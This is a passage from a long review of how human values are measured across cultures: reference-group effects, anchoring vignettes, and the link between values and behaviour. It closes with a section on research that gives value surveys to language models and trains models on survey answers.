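The effect had therefore almost disappeared by the next task, in which nobody used a model. It came mainly from self-enhancement, which rose by .54 to .59 points relative to the control group. Centred scores for self-transcendence fell, but Rahman and colleagues note that the raw scores changed little. This means participants did not report caring much less about other people. Their centred scores fell because they had begun to rate all the items somewhat higher, which raised the average subtracted from each score.

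Participants answered different items in each round, which could itself have changed their scores. In a preliminary study with 100 people, the averages for openness to change and self-enhancement differed by up to .37 points between the three sets of items, about as much as the effect of the conversations. To account for this, Rahman and colleagues varied the order of the sets in the same way in every group and adjusted for which set was used in the analysis. A researcher who gave everyone one set before an event and another afterwards could mistake a difference between the sets for a change in values.

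The experiment cannot show which aspect of the conversations mattered. The groups that talked to a model spent about four minutes longer on the second round than the control group, and had to put their thoughts into words. Four minutes of discussing the dilemma with another person, or thinking about it alone, might have had a similar effect. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the shared direction reflects priorities the models tend to express, but the experiment did not test this.

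This result gives survey researchers a reason to ask about values before other topics, or at least to keep the preceding questions the same. It is also relevant to the German interviews, in which Ukrainian refugees were unsure which period of their lives to describe. Some changes last longer than those in this experiment. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise designed to change people's values that still had detectable effects four weeks later.

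## Whether stated priorities match what people do

A country's ranking of values can be consistent across repeated measurements and still be a poor guide to how people there live. Respondents may judge themselves by local standards, or endorse values they have never thought much about. Studies find links between values and behaviour, but the evidence is much better for differences between people in one country than between countries.

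### Judging oneself against the neighbours

Suppose Maria lives in a village where nearly everyone goes to Mass every Sunday, and she goes about twice a month. Karin lives in a city where hardly anyone she knows goes to church, and she goes at Christmas and Easter. Both rate the importance of religious tradition in their lives from 1 to 6. Maria answers 4 because she feels lax beside her neighbours, while Karin answers 5 because she feels unusually observant.

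People understand themselves partly by comparison with others like them, so respondents in different countries may apply different standards to the same question. Heine, Lehman and colleagues named this the reference-group effect in their 2002 paper *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (Likert scales are rating scales such as those from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".)

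Heine and colleagues wanted to explain why questionnaires did not show East Asians to be more collectivist than North Americans, as psychologists widely believed they were. Collectivism is the tendency to put a group's goals above one's own. Of 76 published comparisons, 42 went in the expected direction and 34 in the other, which is no better than chance.

The researchers then asked 14 academics who specialised in Japan, none of them psychologists, whether each of 23 statements from a common questionnaire was more characteristic of Japanese or of North Americans. On balance the academics agreed with the common view about all 23, and nearly unanimously about 16.

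Heine and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Everyone completed it three times, once in its usual form, once comparing themselves with "most Japanese", and once comparing themselves with "most North Americans". The expected differences between Canadians and Japanese were larger when the questionnaire named a comparison group. In a further study, people of different cultural backgrounds living in the same country differed more in collectivism than people living in different countries did, as would be expected if people who share a country also share a standard of comparison.

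The second of these studies has an obvious weakness, because a Japanese student who compares herself with "most North Americans" may only be repeating the stereotype that North Americans are independent. The 14 academics could have shared it, despite an average of 24 years in Japan. Takano and Osaka, whom Heine and colleagues cite, argue that the belief in Japanese collectivism is a mistake, left over from a period up to the Second World War when the Japanese were under unusual pressure to act together. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Your Understanding of Collectivism Is Probably Wrong* also doubts that better questionnaires would solve the puzzle, and suggests that the concept of collectivism may be at fault. The study of people within one country is less open to this objection, because it did not ask anyone to think about another nation.

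### How far the effect can go

A simple model helps to show what comparison with neighbours can do to the figures. Let x be how much a person cares about a value, m the average in that person's country, and w the weight the person gives to the comparison, from 0 to 1. The person's answer is

answer = a + b(x − wm), with b greater than zero.

The average answer in a country is a + b(1 − w)m. If b is 1 and w is .7, two countries that truly differ by one point differ by only .3 in their average answers. The effect can reverse the order of two individuals, such as Maria and Karin, but it can't reverse two countries' averages unless w is greater than 1. Comparisons within a country are unaffected because m is the same for everyone there.

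In the pan-cultural baseline, average ratings of benevolence and power are more than two points apart, which gives some reason to think that w is well below 1. If w were 1, people would compare themselves only with their neighbours on every value, and the two averages would be about equal everywhere unless the wording of the items separated them. Fischer and Schwartz also reported that such comparisons did not explain their finding that countries have similar values. The usual tests of invariance do little to detect these comparisons, because a local standard can shift the answers to all the items for a value together.

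*What's Wrong With the Reference Group Effect in Cross-Cultural Research?* (Kusano and Jami, 2025) challenges the effect using three large international datasets on how people rate their own social and economic position. Average ratings were strongly and positively related to national wealth, but they should have been unrelated if people compared themselves only with their compatriots. Kusano and Jami conclude that most respondents interpret such scales in a single, absolute way.

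Their results rule out a w close to 1 for wealth but are compatible with quite a large effect. If w were .5 everywhere, every measured gap between countries would be half its true size, but the correlation with national wealth could still be very high, because a correlation does not depend on the size of the gaps. Wealth is also easier to judge in absolute terms than tradition. People can see on television how the rich live abroad, but they have fewer chances to see how much people elsewhere care about their own customs.

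### Scenarios and anchoring vignettes

In *Validity Problems Comparing Values Across Cultures and Possible Solutions*, Peng, Nisbett and Wong (1997) compared several ways of asking about values by checking Chinese and American answers against the predictions of experts on the two cultures. Heine and colleagues report that rankings and ratings accounted for virtually none of the variance in the experts' predictions, whereas answers to concrete scenarios about the same values did reflect those predictions.

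A scenario might describe a student who wants to study music although her parents want her to study medicine, and ask what she should do. Respondents choose between two courses of action, so they don't have to decide how much independence counts as a lot. But the answer is a situated priority, meaning how someone ranks values in one concrete case, and it may change if the parents are ill or the student has little talent. Covering ten values would take many scenarios. The criterion is also open to the objection about stereotypes, since the experts predicted the answers rather than observing behaviour.

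Anchoring vignettes keep the rating scale but are meant to measure the standard each respondent applies when using it. Gary King and others set out the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004). Respondents rate themselves, then use the same scale to rate several people described in short passages. Researchers then compare each respondent's self-rating with the ratings that respondent gave the people described.

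For Maria and Karin, one vignette might describe a woman who goes to church only at Christmas and Easter, and another might describe a woman who goes every Sunday.

| | Own rating | Christmas and Easter vignette | Every Sunday vignette | Corrected position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Karin | 5 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

The corrected position is 1 for someone below the first vignette, 2 if level with it, 3 if between the two, 4 if level with the second, and 5 if above it. Karin's own rating is higher than Maria's, but Maria's corrected position is higher. With J vignettes there are 2J + 1 possible positions, provided the respondent puts the vignettes in the intended order.

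King and colleagues' best-known example concerns how much say people have in government. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexican respondents did, but about 40% of the Chinese respondents rated themselves below a vignette character who had no influence and suffered in silence. After the researchers adjusted for how respondents rated the vignettes, the Mexicans had more say than the Chinese.

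The method depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that respondents use the same standard for themselves as for the people in the vignettes. Maria would violate it if she excused her own absences from Mass but not other people's. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level of whatever is being measured.

Vignette equivalence is the harder assumption to satisfy for values. For a Catholic, going to church only twice a year may mean neglecting an obligation, while for a Lutheran it may be respectable. In a country where people express tradition through rites for their ancestors, vignettes about churchgoing are of little use. A value is also a motive, and a woman described as going to church every Sunday may go to avoid gossip, which Schwartz would count as conformity. Vignettes therefore work better for questions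 about political influence or health than for values, although they could help with values that people express in similar ways in the countries compared.

### Looking good

People may also adjust their answers to make a good impression. In *Value priorities and social desirability*, Schwartz, Verkasalo and colleagues (1997) distinguished a habit of giving flattering answers from a real connection between people's values and their need for approval. If flattering answers were a habit, people who want to look good should rate values in general as more important and match their ratings to what those around them consider important. If the connection were real, they should care more about conformity, security, benevolence and tradition, which promote social harmony, and less about hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, achievement and power, which can disturb it.

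Schwartz and colleagues gave 207 Israeli adults and 131 Finnish social work students a values survey and the Marlowe–Crowne scale, which asks people whether they do admirable but rare things, such as never hesitating to help someone in trouble. A person who claims many of these is probably exaggerating. In both samples, the researchers found support for a real connection between people's values and their scores on the scale. They found weak evidence that people with high scores rated values in general as more important, and no evidence that these people matched their ratings to those of the people around them.

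The negative link with self-direction is the most informative part of the prediction. Self-direction ranks near the top of the baseline in most countries, so people who only wanted to give a popular answer should have rated it higher. The link with benevolence is harder to interpret, because sincere concern for others and a wish to seem kind would both produce it.

This research concerns differences between individuals rather than a society's approval of a value, so it can't detect embarrassment about wanting power if nearly everyone in a country feels it. Round 12 of the European Social Survey offers a partial test because some people answer with an interviewer and others without one. Higher power scores in the group without an interviewer would suggest embarrassment, unless the difference came from who agreed to take part.

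Socially approved answers can still be sincere. People raised to admire helping others may come to care about it a great deal. They may also repeat that it is important without ever having considered why.

### Values as truisms

Maio and Olson (1998) examined that last possibility in *Values as Truisms*. A truism is a belief that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions, so people seldom have reasons ready to support it. Most people would say equality and honesty are important, but few have had to defend either against someone who disagreed.

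Maio and Olson found that asking participants to analyse their reasons for holding particular values led them to change their ratings of those values. The ratings changed much less when the researchers had first given participants arguments to draw on. These results fit the idea that people lack well-developed reasons for their values, since someone who already has such reasons has little cause to change their mind when asked to think of some.

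In later experiments, Maio, Olson and others found that people who had thought about their reasons for a value acted more in line with it. Thinking about reasons may help people recognize when a value applies. Someone who has never thought about why equality matters can rate it 7 on the SVS and not notice that it applies to how they share housework.

A high rating in a survey may be sincere and stay the same a year later, yet have little influence on behaviour because the person rarely thinks about the value. Rahman and colleagues found that priorities shifted after a ten-minute conversation. This would be easier to understand if some ratings had little reasoning behind them, although their experiment did not test this.

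### How strongly values predict behaviour

In *Values and Behavior* (2003), Bardi and Schwartz compared the importance of each of the ten values with how often people did things that should express it. The strength of the relationship varied a lot:

- Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the matching behaviour.
- Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related to it.
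- Security, conformity, achievement and benevolence were only marginally related to it.

Even a strong correlation leaves a good deal unexplained. If two measures follow a joint normal distribution and correlate at r, the probability that the person who scores higher on one of them also scores higher on the other is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

If a value and a behavior correlate at .30, the person who holds the value more strongly will also show more of the behavior in about 60% of pairs. At .60 the figure is about 70%, and with no relationship it is 50%. A researcher who knows only that Ana cares more than Ben about benevolence cannot say much about which of them helps more.

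Bardi and Schwartz suggest that norms account for the weaker links between values and behaviour. If an office expects everyone to contribute to farewell presents, people who care little about their colleagues will contribute too, so contributing will not show who cares most. A thrill-seeker who takes up climbing, by contrast, does so without social pressure. This would explain why benevolence ranks first in most countries yet predicts behaviour weakly.

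In such studies, the same person often reports both their values and their behaviour, which can make the link look stronger than it is. People who think of themselves as adventurous may remember their adventures and forget their evenings at home. The questions can also overlap. Asking whether someone values tradition is close to asking whether they observe traditional customs on holidays. Bardi and Schwartz therefore also asked people who knew the participants, such as their partners, to report on the participants' behaviour. These reports were less closely related to the participants' values than their own reports were.

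Real-time reports reduce errors of memory. Skimina, Cieciuch and others had people report several times a day what they were doing, and still found links between values and everyday behaviour, though mostly small ones. Small links are to be expected when each report covers a single moment, because what someone is doing at three on a Tuesday depends mainly on their job. Suppose each report correlates at .10 with a value, and any two reports from the same person also correlate at .10. The average of k reports then correlates with the value at

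.10√k / √[1 + .10(k − 1)].

With seven reports a day for a week, k is 49 and the correlation is about .29. A value may therefore be only weakly related to any single act and still have a noticeable relationship to how someone spends a week.

A single correlation can also hide differences between people. Lee, Bardi and others, in *Are Value–Behavior Relations Stronger than Previously Thought?* (2022), estimated the link at different levels of importance and found that it was stronger among people who gave a value high importance. For example, people who are mildly fond of nature may act much like those who are indifferent to it, while people who care intensely may give up flying when those who care a good deal do not. Importance is not the only factor, though, because people tend to rate benevolence as highly important, yet it is not among the best predictors of behaviour.

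In *Value Priorities and Behavior*, Schwartz objects to studies that examine only one or two values. Actions usually involve trade-offs between values, so a person's full ranking should predict their behavior better than their score on any single value.

Hanel and colleagues compared how well different questionnaires predicted behaviour among 271 psychology students at Cardiff University. They expected the best predictor of prosocial behaviour to be a measure of social value orientation, in which people divide points between themselves and someone else, because dividing points is itself a kind of prosocial behaviour. But that measure explained variation only in pro-environmental behaviour. The 57-item PVQ was the strongest predictor of prosocial behaviour, pro-environmental behaviour and mental health. This is encouraging evidence that stated values predict behaviour, although the students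 answered everything in one online survey, and 212 of the 236 in the main analysis were women.

### Watching what people do

Fewer studies observe behaviour directly. Sagiv, Sverdlik and Schwarz (2011) found that people who put the welfare of others above their own power and success tended to cooperate more in experimental games. These games measure behaviour separately from stated values, because participants state their values in one task and show something about how they behave in another.

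Maio, Pakizeh and others also tested behaviour in their experiments that changed the importance of people's values. They used tasks that brought particular values to mind without asking participants to act on them. Participants reminded of achievement did better at puzzles and helped an experimenter less, while those reminded of benevolence did worse at puzzles and helped more. These results are evidence that values influence behaviour rather than just accompany it, and they fit the opposition between achievement and benevolence in Schwartz's circle. However, other researchers have often failed to reproduce experiments of this general kind, so the findings need further confirmation.

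Nearly all this evidence concerns differences between individuals, so it doesn't validate comparisons of countries. In both Denmark and Japan, people who care more about others may volunteer more, but the difference in volunteering between the two countries may depend on their welfare systems, working hours and charities. The reference-group model gives another reason for caution. If people rate themselves against their neighbours, the measured gaps between countries shrink, while correlations within each country remain intact.

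Research on personality illustrates the problem. *What do cross-national comparisons of personality traits tell us?* compared countries on measures that should reflect conscientiousness. National averages of people's ratings of themselves and of people they knew did not correlate with these measures, but perceptions of each country's national character correlated strongly. People may judge national character accurately but rate themselves by local standards. But stereotypes may also follow visible signs of order and prosperity, and so match the measures even if the inhabitants are no more conscientious than anyone else.

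Heine and colleagues give the example of the United States, where Southerners and Northerners differ only slightly in their answers to attitude questions about physical aggression. Nisbett and Cohen found larger differences in archives, field studies, physiological measurements and behaviour, so the questionnaires alone would make the two regions seem more alike than they are.

### When values and practices point in opposite directions

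In the GLOBE study, a comparison of leadership and culture led by Robert House, around 17,000 managers in 62 societies answered questions about nine features of their society, such as how unequally it distributes power and how much it plans for the future. They described both how things are, which GLOBE called practices, and how things should be, which it called values.

Correlations between practices and values were negative for seven of the nine features, ranging from about −.3 to about −.6. Societies that valued planning more, for example, tended to plan less. Gender egalitarianism was the clear exception, with a positive correlation. The reference-group effect cannot explain the negative correlations by itself because, in the model above, comparison with neighbours shrinks differences between countries but does not reverse them.

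Maseland and van Hoorn (2009) draw on economics in *Explaining the Negative Correlation between Values and Practices* to argue that survey questions about values measure marginal preferences, meaning how much people want a little more of something given what they already have. An extra unit usually adds less when people already have a lot, so people in a society that plans a great deal may want little more planning even if they value it highly.

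Suppose a society gets satisfaction v ln x from an amount x of some good, where v is how much it values that good. Its satisfaction then rises at the rate v/x as x increases.

| | How much it values the good (v) | Amount it has (x) | Value of a little more (v/x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Society B | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Society A values the good more, but Society B wants more of it. If respondents report v/x, Society B will appear to value the good twice as highly as Society A does.

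This resembles both Inglehart's idea that people value what is scarce and a second explanation that Peng, Nisbett and Wong gave for their own results, that people come to value what they are deprived of. They noted that Singaporean Chinese were more likely than Americans to value "choosing own goals", while Americans were more likely to value "humility". Taken literally, these answers would suggest that free choice is more characteristic of Singapore and modesty more characteristic of America.

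However, Maseland and van Hoorn's argument explains the negative correlations in GLOBE only if managers answered as if they had been asked how much things should change. The questions asked how things should be. If each unit of the good has a constant cost c, the best amount is v/c, where v/x equals c. That amount depends on how much the society values the good, not on how much it has, and it is higher for Society A than for Society B. Still, a manager frustrated by disorganised public services might well choose the top of the scale to say "far more than now". The exception for gender egalitarianism also needs explaining, since societies with more equality seem to want more of it than others do.

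The problem is probably less serious for Schwartz's questionnaires, because they ask about guiding principles in a person's own life rather than what society lacks. But "choosing own goals" and "humility" are both SVS items, so the problem can still affect them. The Singaporean teachers rated self-direction as a whole well below the baseline, which is hard to explain by deprivation if Singaporeans do have less freedom to choose.

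Practices and values can also differ because they have different causes. *Ecological and Psychosocial Uniqueness of Collectivist Practices Versus Mindsets* (2026) separates practices, such as living in an extended family, from mindsets, such as preferring "us" over "them", and reports that the two relate differently to other variables. A couple may live with their parents because rents are high, and someone who wants a large household may live alone because their relatives have moved abroad. Counting households therefore can't replace asking people about their values, even though it avoids the problems of rating scales.

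### The same value in different acts

People can act on the same value in different ways. The Association for Psychological Science article says that a high-school student in Shanghai might do "my own thing" by wearing red shoes, while a New Yorker might do it by living alone for 30 years. Both might agree strongly with a statement about independence, but an observer who measured independence by counting people who live alone would miss the student.

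In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel, Maio and others call the concrete behaviour that people associate with a value its instantiation. In the first of their two studies, with 630 students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, only Indians mentioned caste as an example of equality.

The second study tested whether the students understood the values themselves differently. In it, 677 students looked at examples of behaviour and judged which value each one expressed. They generally chose the right value, even for examples that only people in another country had come up with. A British student who would never think of caste when asked about equality can still recognise opposition to caste discrimination as an example of equality.

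These results suggest that the abstract meaning of values is more widely shared than the acts people typically associate with them. Local circumstances probably account for much of the difference, since nobody can oppose caste discrimination where there are no castes. However, the participants were all students, and recognising an act as an example of a value doesn't show how much weight someone gives it. Someone may accept that sharing housework equally is an example of equality but think it matters much less than equal voting rights.

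Researchers who test values against behaviour need to know which acts express a value in each country. If they measured benevolence by donations to registered charities, they would underestimate it wherever people mainly help by supporting relatives or lending money to neighbours. Asking people in each country for examples first would reduce this error. But the lists would differ between countries, so their totals would not be directly comparable. Researchers would do better to compare how strongly values predict the acts listed in each country.

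## Using value surveys to assess and guide AI systems

Some researchers give a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, a questionnaire written for people and compare its answers with national survey data. Others train or prompt a model to bring its answers closer to a chosen set of ratings. Still others ask people directly what AI systems should prioritise. The gap between stated values and conduct complicates all three approaches, as it does research on people. Models pose an additional problem because their answers can change a good deal when someone reverses the order of the options.

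### Giving a model a questionnaire written for people

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic put 2,556 multiple-choice survey questions to one of the company's models and compared the probability it gave each option with the share of people in each country who chose it. The question set, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,203 questions from Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey.

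Call the model's probabilities P, the country's shares Q, and the average of the two M. The Jensen–Shannon distance between model and country is

√[½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)].

The similarity is 1 minus this distance, averaged over the questions. It is 1 if the model and the country match exactly, and 0 if they have no answers in common.

This measure reflects both which answer a model favors and how strongly it favors it. A model that always picks the first of two options has a similarity of .77 to a country where 90% of people pick that option, but only .44 to a country that splits evenly. Anthropic's model often gave one answer a very high probability. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

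Overall, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. The democracy question shows that even the most similar answers may not be close.

Durmus and colleagues then asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond. Its answers moved towards those of people in that country, but sometimes went too far. About 31% of Russians and a similar share of Americans said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% when the prompt named no country, and 73.9% when asked to answer as a Russian, with the explanation that Russians hold conservative views. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the model's answers closer to those of people who speak these languages.

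*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) used only the ten questions that place countries on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The map's two dimensions run from survival to self-expression values and from traditional to secular values. A later version of the study compares five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024 with 107 countries and territories.

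When Tao and colleagues told all five models to answer as "an average human being", their answers fell near those of the English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the map. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10. When it was told to answer as someone born and living in a given country, its average distance from the countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance from Jordan shrank to 0.36, but the distance from Finland grew to 2.43. Naming the country improved the match for 71% of countries with GPT-4o and 81% with GPT-4-turbo.

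The Jordan result is impressive, but it concerns two coordinates calculated from ten answers. A model could match Jordan's averages on these questions and still answer other questions in ways few Jordanians would. Like any national average, the coordinates also don't show how much Jordanians disagree.

### How far the answers depend on the format

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether such results hold when the method changes slightly. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions. The options ran from "very important" down in some versions and from "not at all important" up in others. The models replied with either a number or the full text of an option.

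With all answers rescaled from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data was .114. Changing the format often shifted a model's answers by more than that. Someone placing a model among countries could therefore get a different result just by reversing the order of the options. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings of their prompt, but these varied only the description of the respondent, such as "typical person" or "world citizen".

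People also answer differently when a survey's format changes. Khan and colleagues compared the shifts in models' answers with differences between countries. They did not compare them with how far the same format changes would shift people's answers, so their result does not show that models are less consistent than people. However, cross-national surveys usually use the same format in every country, which makes comparisons between countries safer than comparisons between a country and a model.

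Khan and colleagues also looked for preferences that models might show in a task without stating them. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in pairs with opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The five models then judged 600 such pairs, 100 for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. Asking a model to explain itself before giving a rating strongly affected its preference between long-term and short-term orientation (.77 on the researchers' measure) but barely affected its preference on power distance (.02). Telling it to judge as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also affected its preferences on some dimensions but not others.

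Asking for reasons is a bigger change than reversing a list, because it may cause details in a letter to affect a model's answer when they otherwise wouldn't. The result resembles Maio and Olson's finding that people changed their ratings of values after analysing their reasons for holding them.

A model that resembles a country on one dimension may not resemble it on others. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then tried to reproduce the groups from fewer dimensions. With only one or two, they did little better than chance. This happened with both human data and the models' answers, so the problem lies in summarising a culture by a few scores.

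Khan and colleagues' results on prompting look much worse than those of Tao and colleagues. When models answered as people from a given country, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. Using software to optimise the prompt on real survey answers reduced this ratio to 1.94. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from another country are a better stand-in for a population than a model told to imitate it.

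The two studies measured different things, however. Tao and colleagues tested whether naming a country brings a model's answers closer to that country's, while Khan and colleagues tested whether they come as close as another country's would. Part of the large ratio may also come from comparing single answers with averages. On a four-point scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a model's answer must be 0, .33, .67 or 1, so it can't get closer than .17 to a country that averages .50. Two countries that average .45 and .50 differ by only .05.

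Mazeika and others made GPT-4o choose between saving people in different countries, and reported that it valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries with two response scales. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included one.

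As with ties in Rokeach's rankings, a forced choice can make indifference look like a preference. But neutral answers don't prove that a model is indifferent. Developers train models to avoid offensive statements, and a model that answers neutrally might still favour one country in a task that never mentions the comparison. Any report of the forced order should still say that it disappears when models have a neutral option.

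All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may answer more consistently. Khan and colleagues still see value in surveying models, but recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and deliberately try to overturn their own results. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the World Values Survey as particularly suitable for measuring how far models depart from human cultures. This use of the survey is reasonable if researchers vary the order of the options, the labels and the neutral option, and report how much the results change.

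Even if a model's answers were perfectly consistent, it would be unclear what they measure. Comparing a model with a country assumes measurement invariance between them, and Schwartz's questionnaires often failed the strict test of it even between human populations. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that these surveys have limited validity for models, which they were not designed to assess. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in earlier tests, multilingual models' value rankings correlated only weakly with survey results and differed between types of model.

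A model can also fill in a questionnaire on behalf of a particular person. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with a chatbot for a month, then compared their answers to the 57-item PVQ with a model's predictions of those answers. The predictions agreed moderately with the answers but overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. Thirteen participants left the study convinced that AI can understand human values, but their confidence is weak evidence of accuracy because people can find a plausible description of themselves persuasive even when it is partly wrong.

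### Training a model on survey answers

If a model's survey answers reflect something that also guides its other output, changing the answers should change that output too. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, tested this on three fairly small models. They wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's ten values, such as one about always being eager to set high standards, and turned them into about 16,000 survey questions answered on a scale from 1 to 6.

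The researchers first recorded how each model rated every statement. Then, for one value at a time, they changed the ratings of all its statements to 1, left the ratings for the other nine values unchanged, and trained the model further on these answers. They trained a control version the same way on the original ratings, so any difference between the two versions should come from the lowered value.

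To see whether the effect went beyond questionnaires, Nie and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A person who cares about security would probably approve of the refusal, but someone who cares less might not. GPT-4o labelled each post with its main value and the verdict that someone with a low commitment to that value would give. Two people checked 290 of these labels and on average found them reasonable.

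The table shows how far lowering each value shifted the models' verdicts in the expected direction. Each percentage point of probability that moves from one verdict to its opposite counts twice, so a gain of 10 can mean that five points moved.

| Value lowered | Falcon3 7B | LLaMA3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
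| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Weighted average | 5.1 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

The training carried over for most values, but by very different amounts. Lowering the priority of security changed Qwen's verdicts about five times as much as LLaMA's. All three models rated conformity lower on the survey, but their verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction. This may be because conformity consists largely of restraint, and Nie and colleagues found that descriptions of actions carried over better than descriptions of restraint or deference. Two other methods of changing the models had much smaller average effects with the same survey statements.

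These results are better evidence than a questionnaire alone because the models had not trained on the Reddit posts. But judging someone else's dispute is still a stated judgment, closer to responding to the scenarios of Peng, Nisbett and Wong than to observed behavior. Nie and colleagues also tried a text-based game in which the model chooses what a character does. Lowering achievement had the clearest effect, as one might expect in a game that rewards success, while lowering power had mixed effects.

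Pushing one value to the bottom of the scale is much cruder than giving a model the priorities of a population. Someone who wanted a model to resemble the average Singaporean teacher would have to raise security slightly, lower self-direction slightly, and leave benevolence unchanged. The experiment doesn't show whether training can make such small adjustments, or whether they would be visible in the model's verdicts.

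Schwartz's theory suggests another difficulty, since changing one value in people tends to change neighbouring and opposing values. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, looked for such side effects in models. They built 29,568 test items, each pairing a social situation with an action that expresses or suppresses a value, and asked four models to judge the actions before and after an attempt to change one value. They then correlated the changes in different values across situations. For example, the changes in security and stimulation are linked if security rises in the same situations where stimulation falls.

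Steering the models with a few examples in the prompt produced an overall index of these links that ranged only from .09 to .15. The index hardly depended on how far the target value moved. Two examples shifted Gemini's judgments about hedonism by .76 and GPT-4o-mini's by .05, but the indexes were .12 and .14. Figures this low are possible only if the index leaves out each value's perfect correlation with itself. In that case, .12 corresponds to a typical correlation of about .04 between the changes in two values.

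Chen and Shen stress that interventions with similar effects on the target can have different side effects, which tests of the target alone would miss. But the links seem weak, at least for prompting. People who checked a sample of the situations also rated them middling on cultural grounding and neutrality, so some side effects may come from how the situations were written.

### From a questionnaire to particular cases

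A model that reproduced a population's survey answers exactly would still need a way to apply them to a request for advice. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) examined whether people's own questionnaire answers are a good guide to how they judge concrete cases. Their dataset, Re³Culture, covers more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with at least 150 in each country.

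Participants filled in the 21-item PVQ and Hofstede's questionnaire. They then chose questions someone might ask a chatbot about topics such as family, work or religion. For each question, they picked and ranked the values that mattered, wrote a response guided by that ranking, and listed inappropriate responses. They did this once for their own views and once for what they thought their community expected. The dataset contains responses to more than 6,000 questions.

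To compare the questionnaire with the cases, Yao and colleagues used a language model to translate the values people had picked into Schwartz's ten. For each pair of values that a participant had ranked differently in a case, they checked whether the questionnaire ranked them in the same order. The orders matched about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a random order. Questionnaires from people with very different profiles matched less often, so a person's own answers contained some information about their judgments, but not much. A success rate of 53% corresponds to a correlation of about .09 by the formula in the previous section.

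The 21-item questionnaire measures nine of the ten values with only two items each, so some mismatch is inevitable. If the difference between two value scores has a reliability of .43, as in the earlier example, the questionnaire would correctly predict the order of the two values only about 73% of the time, even if people applied their true priorities in every case. If the rankings in the cases were equally unreliable, the figure would fall to about 64%. Random error therefore explains part of the shortfall, but probably not all of it.

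The language model that translated the values may have added error that is harder to estimate. If someone writes that a daughter should "respect her parents' sacrifices", the model has to classify this as tradition, conformity or benevolence. These values are close together on Schwartz's circle, and a different classification could reverse the order of a pair. Having two people independently translate the same answers would show how often this happens.

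The choice of cases also made the task hard. Yao and colleagues first used GPT-5.2 to select questions on which different priorities could plausibly lead to different answers. Participants then kept only the questions they rated as important, realistic and distinctive of their culture. The test compared only values that a participant considered relevant to the case, so easy contrasts such as benevolence against power may rarely have come up. A questionnaire might do better on a random sample of everyday requests.

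It might also predict a person's average priorities over many cases better than their priorities in a single case, just as a value may be more closely related to a week's behaviour than to one act. That would be more useful to someone describing a population than to a chatbot that has to answer one question.

Priorities also differed by topic. The figures below show the relative emphasis on two values, averaged over the four cultures.

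| Topic | Conformity | Self-direction |
|---|---|---|
| Law, rights and social justice | .201 | .153 |
| Personal life choices | .115 | .361 |

Conformity ranked ahead of self-direction on legal questions and well behind it on the other topic, so no single order of the ten values can reproduce both rows. But conformity's lead on legal questions is small, and a modest bias in the translation of values could remove it. The drop in self-direction from .361 to .153 is stronger evidence that the topic matters.

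A random part of one country's sample represented that country better than another country's sample did, so these results don't show that culture is irrelevant. But differences between demographic groups within a country were nearly as large as differences between countries (.306 against .354 on the researchers' measure). This fits the earlier finding that most variation in values lies within countries.

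Language models were a poor substitute for participants. Telling the models a person's country and demographic group helped, but their answers varied less than people's. Their answers were usually closer to the views of people aged 18 to 44 than to those of older people. They were also closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants themselves believed. That would explain answers like the one about Russians and unmarried sex, in which the model described Russians' reputation more than Russians themselves.

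### What preferences between answers reveal

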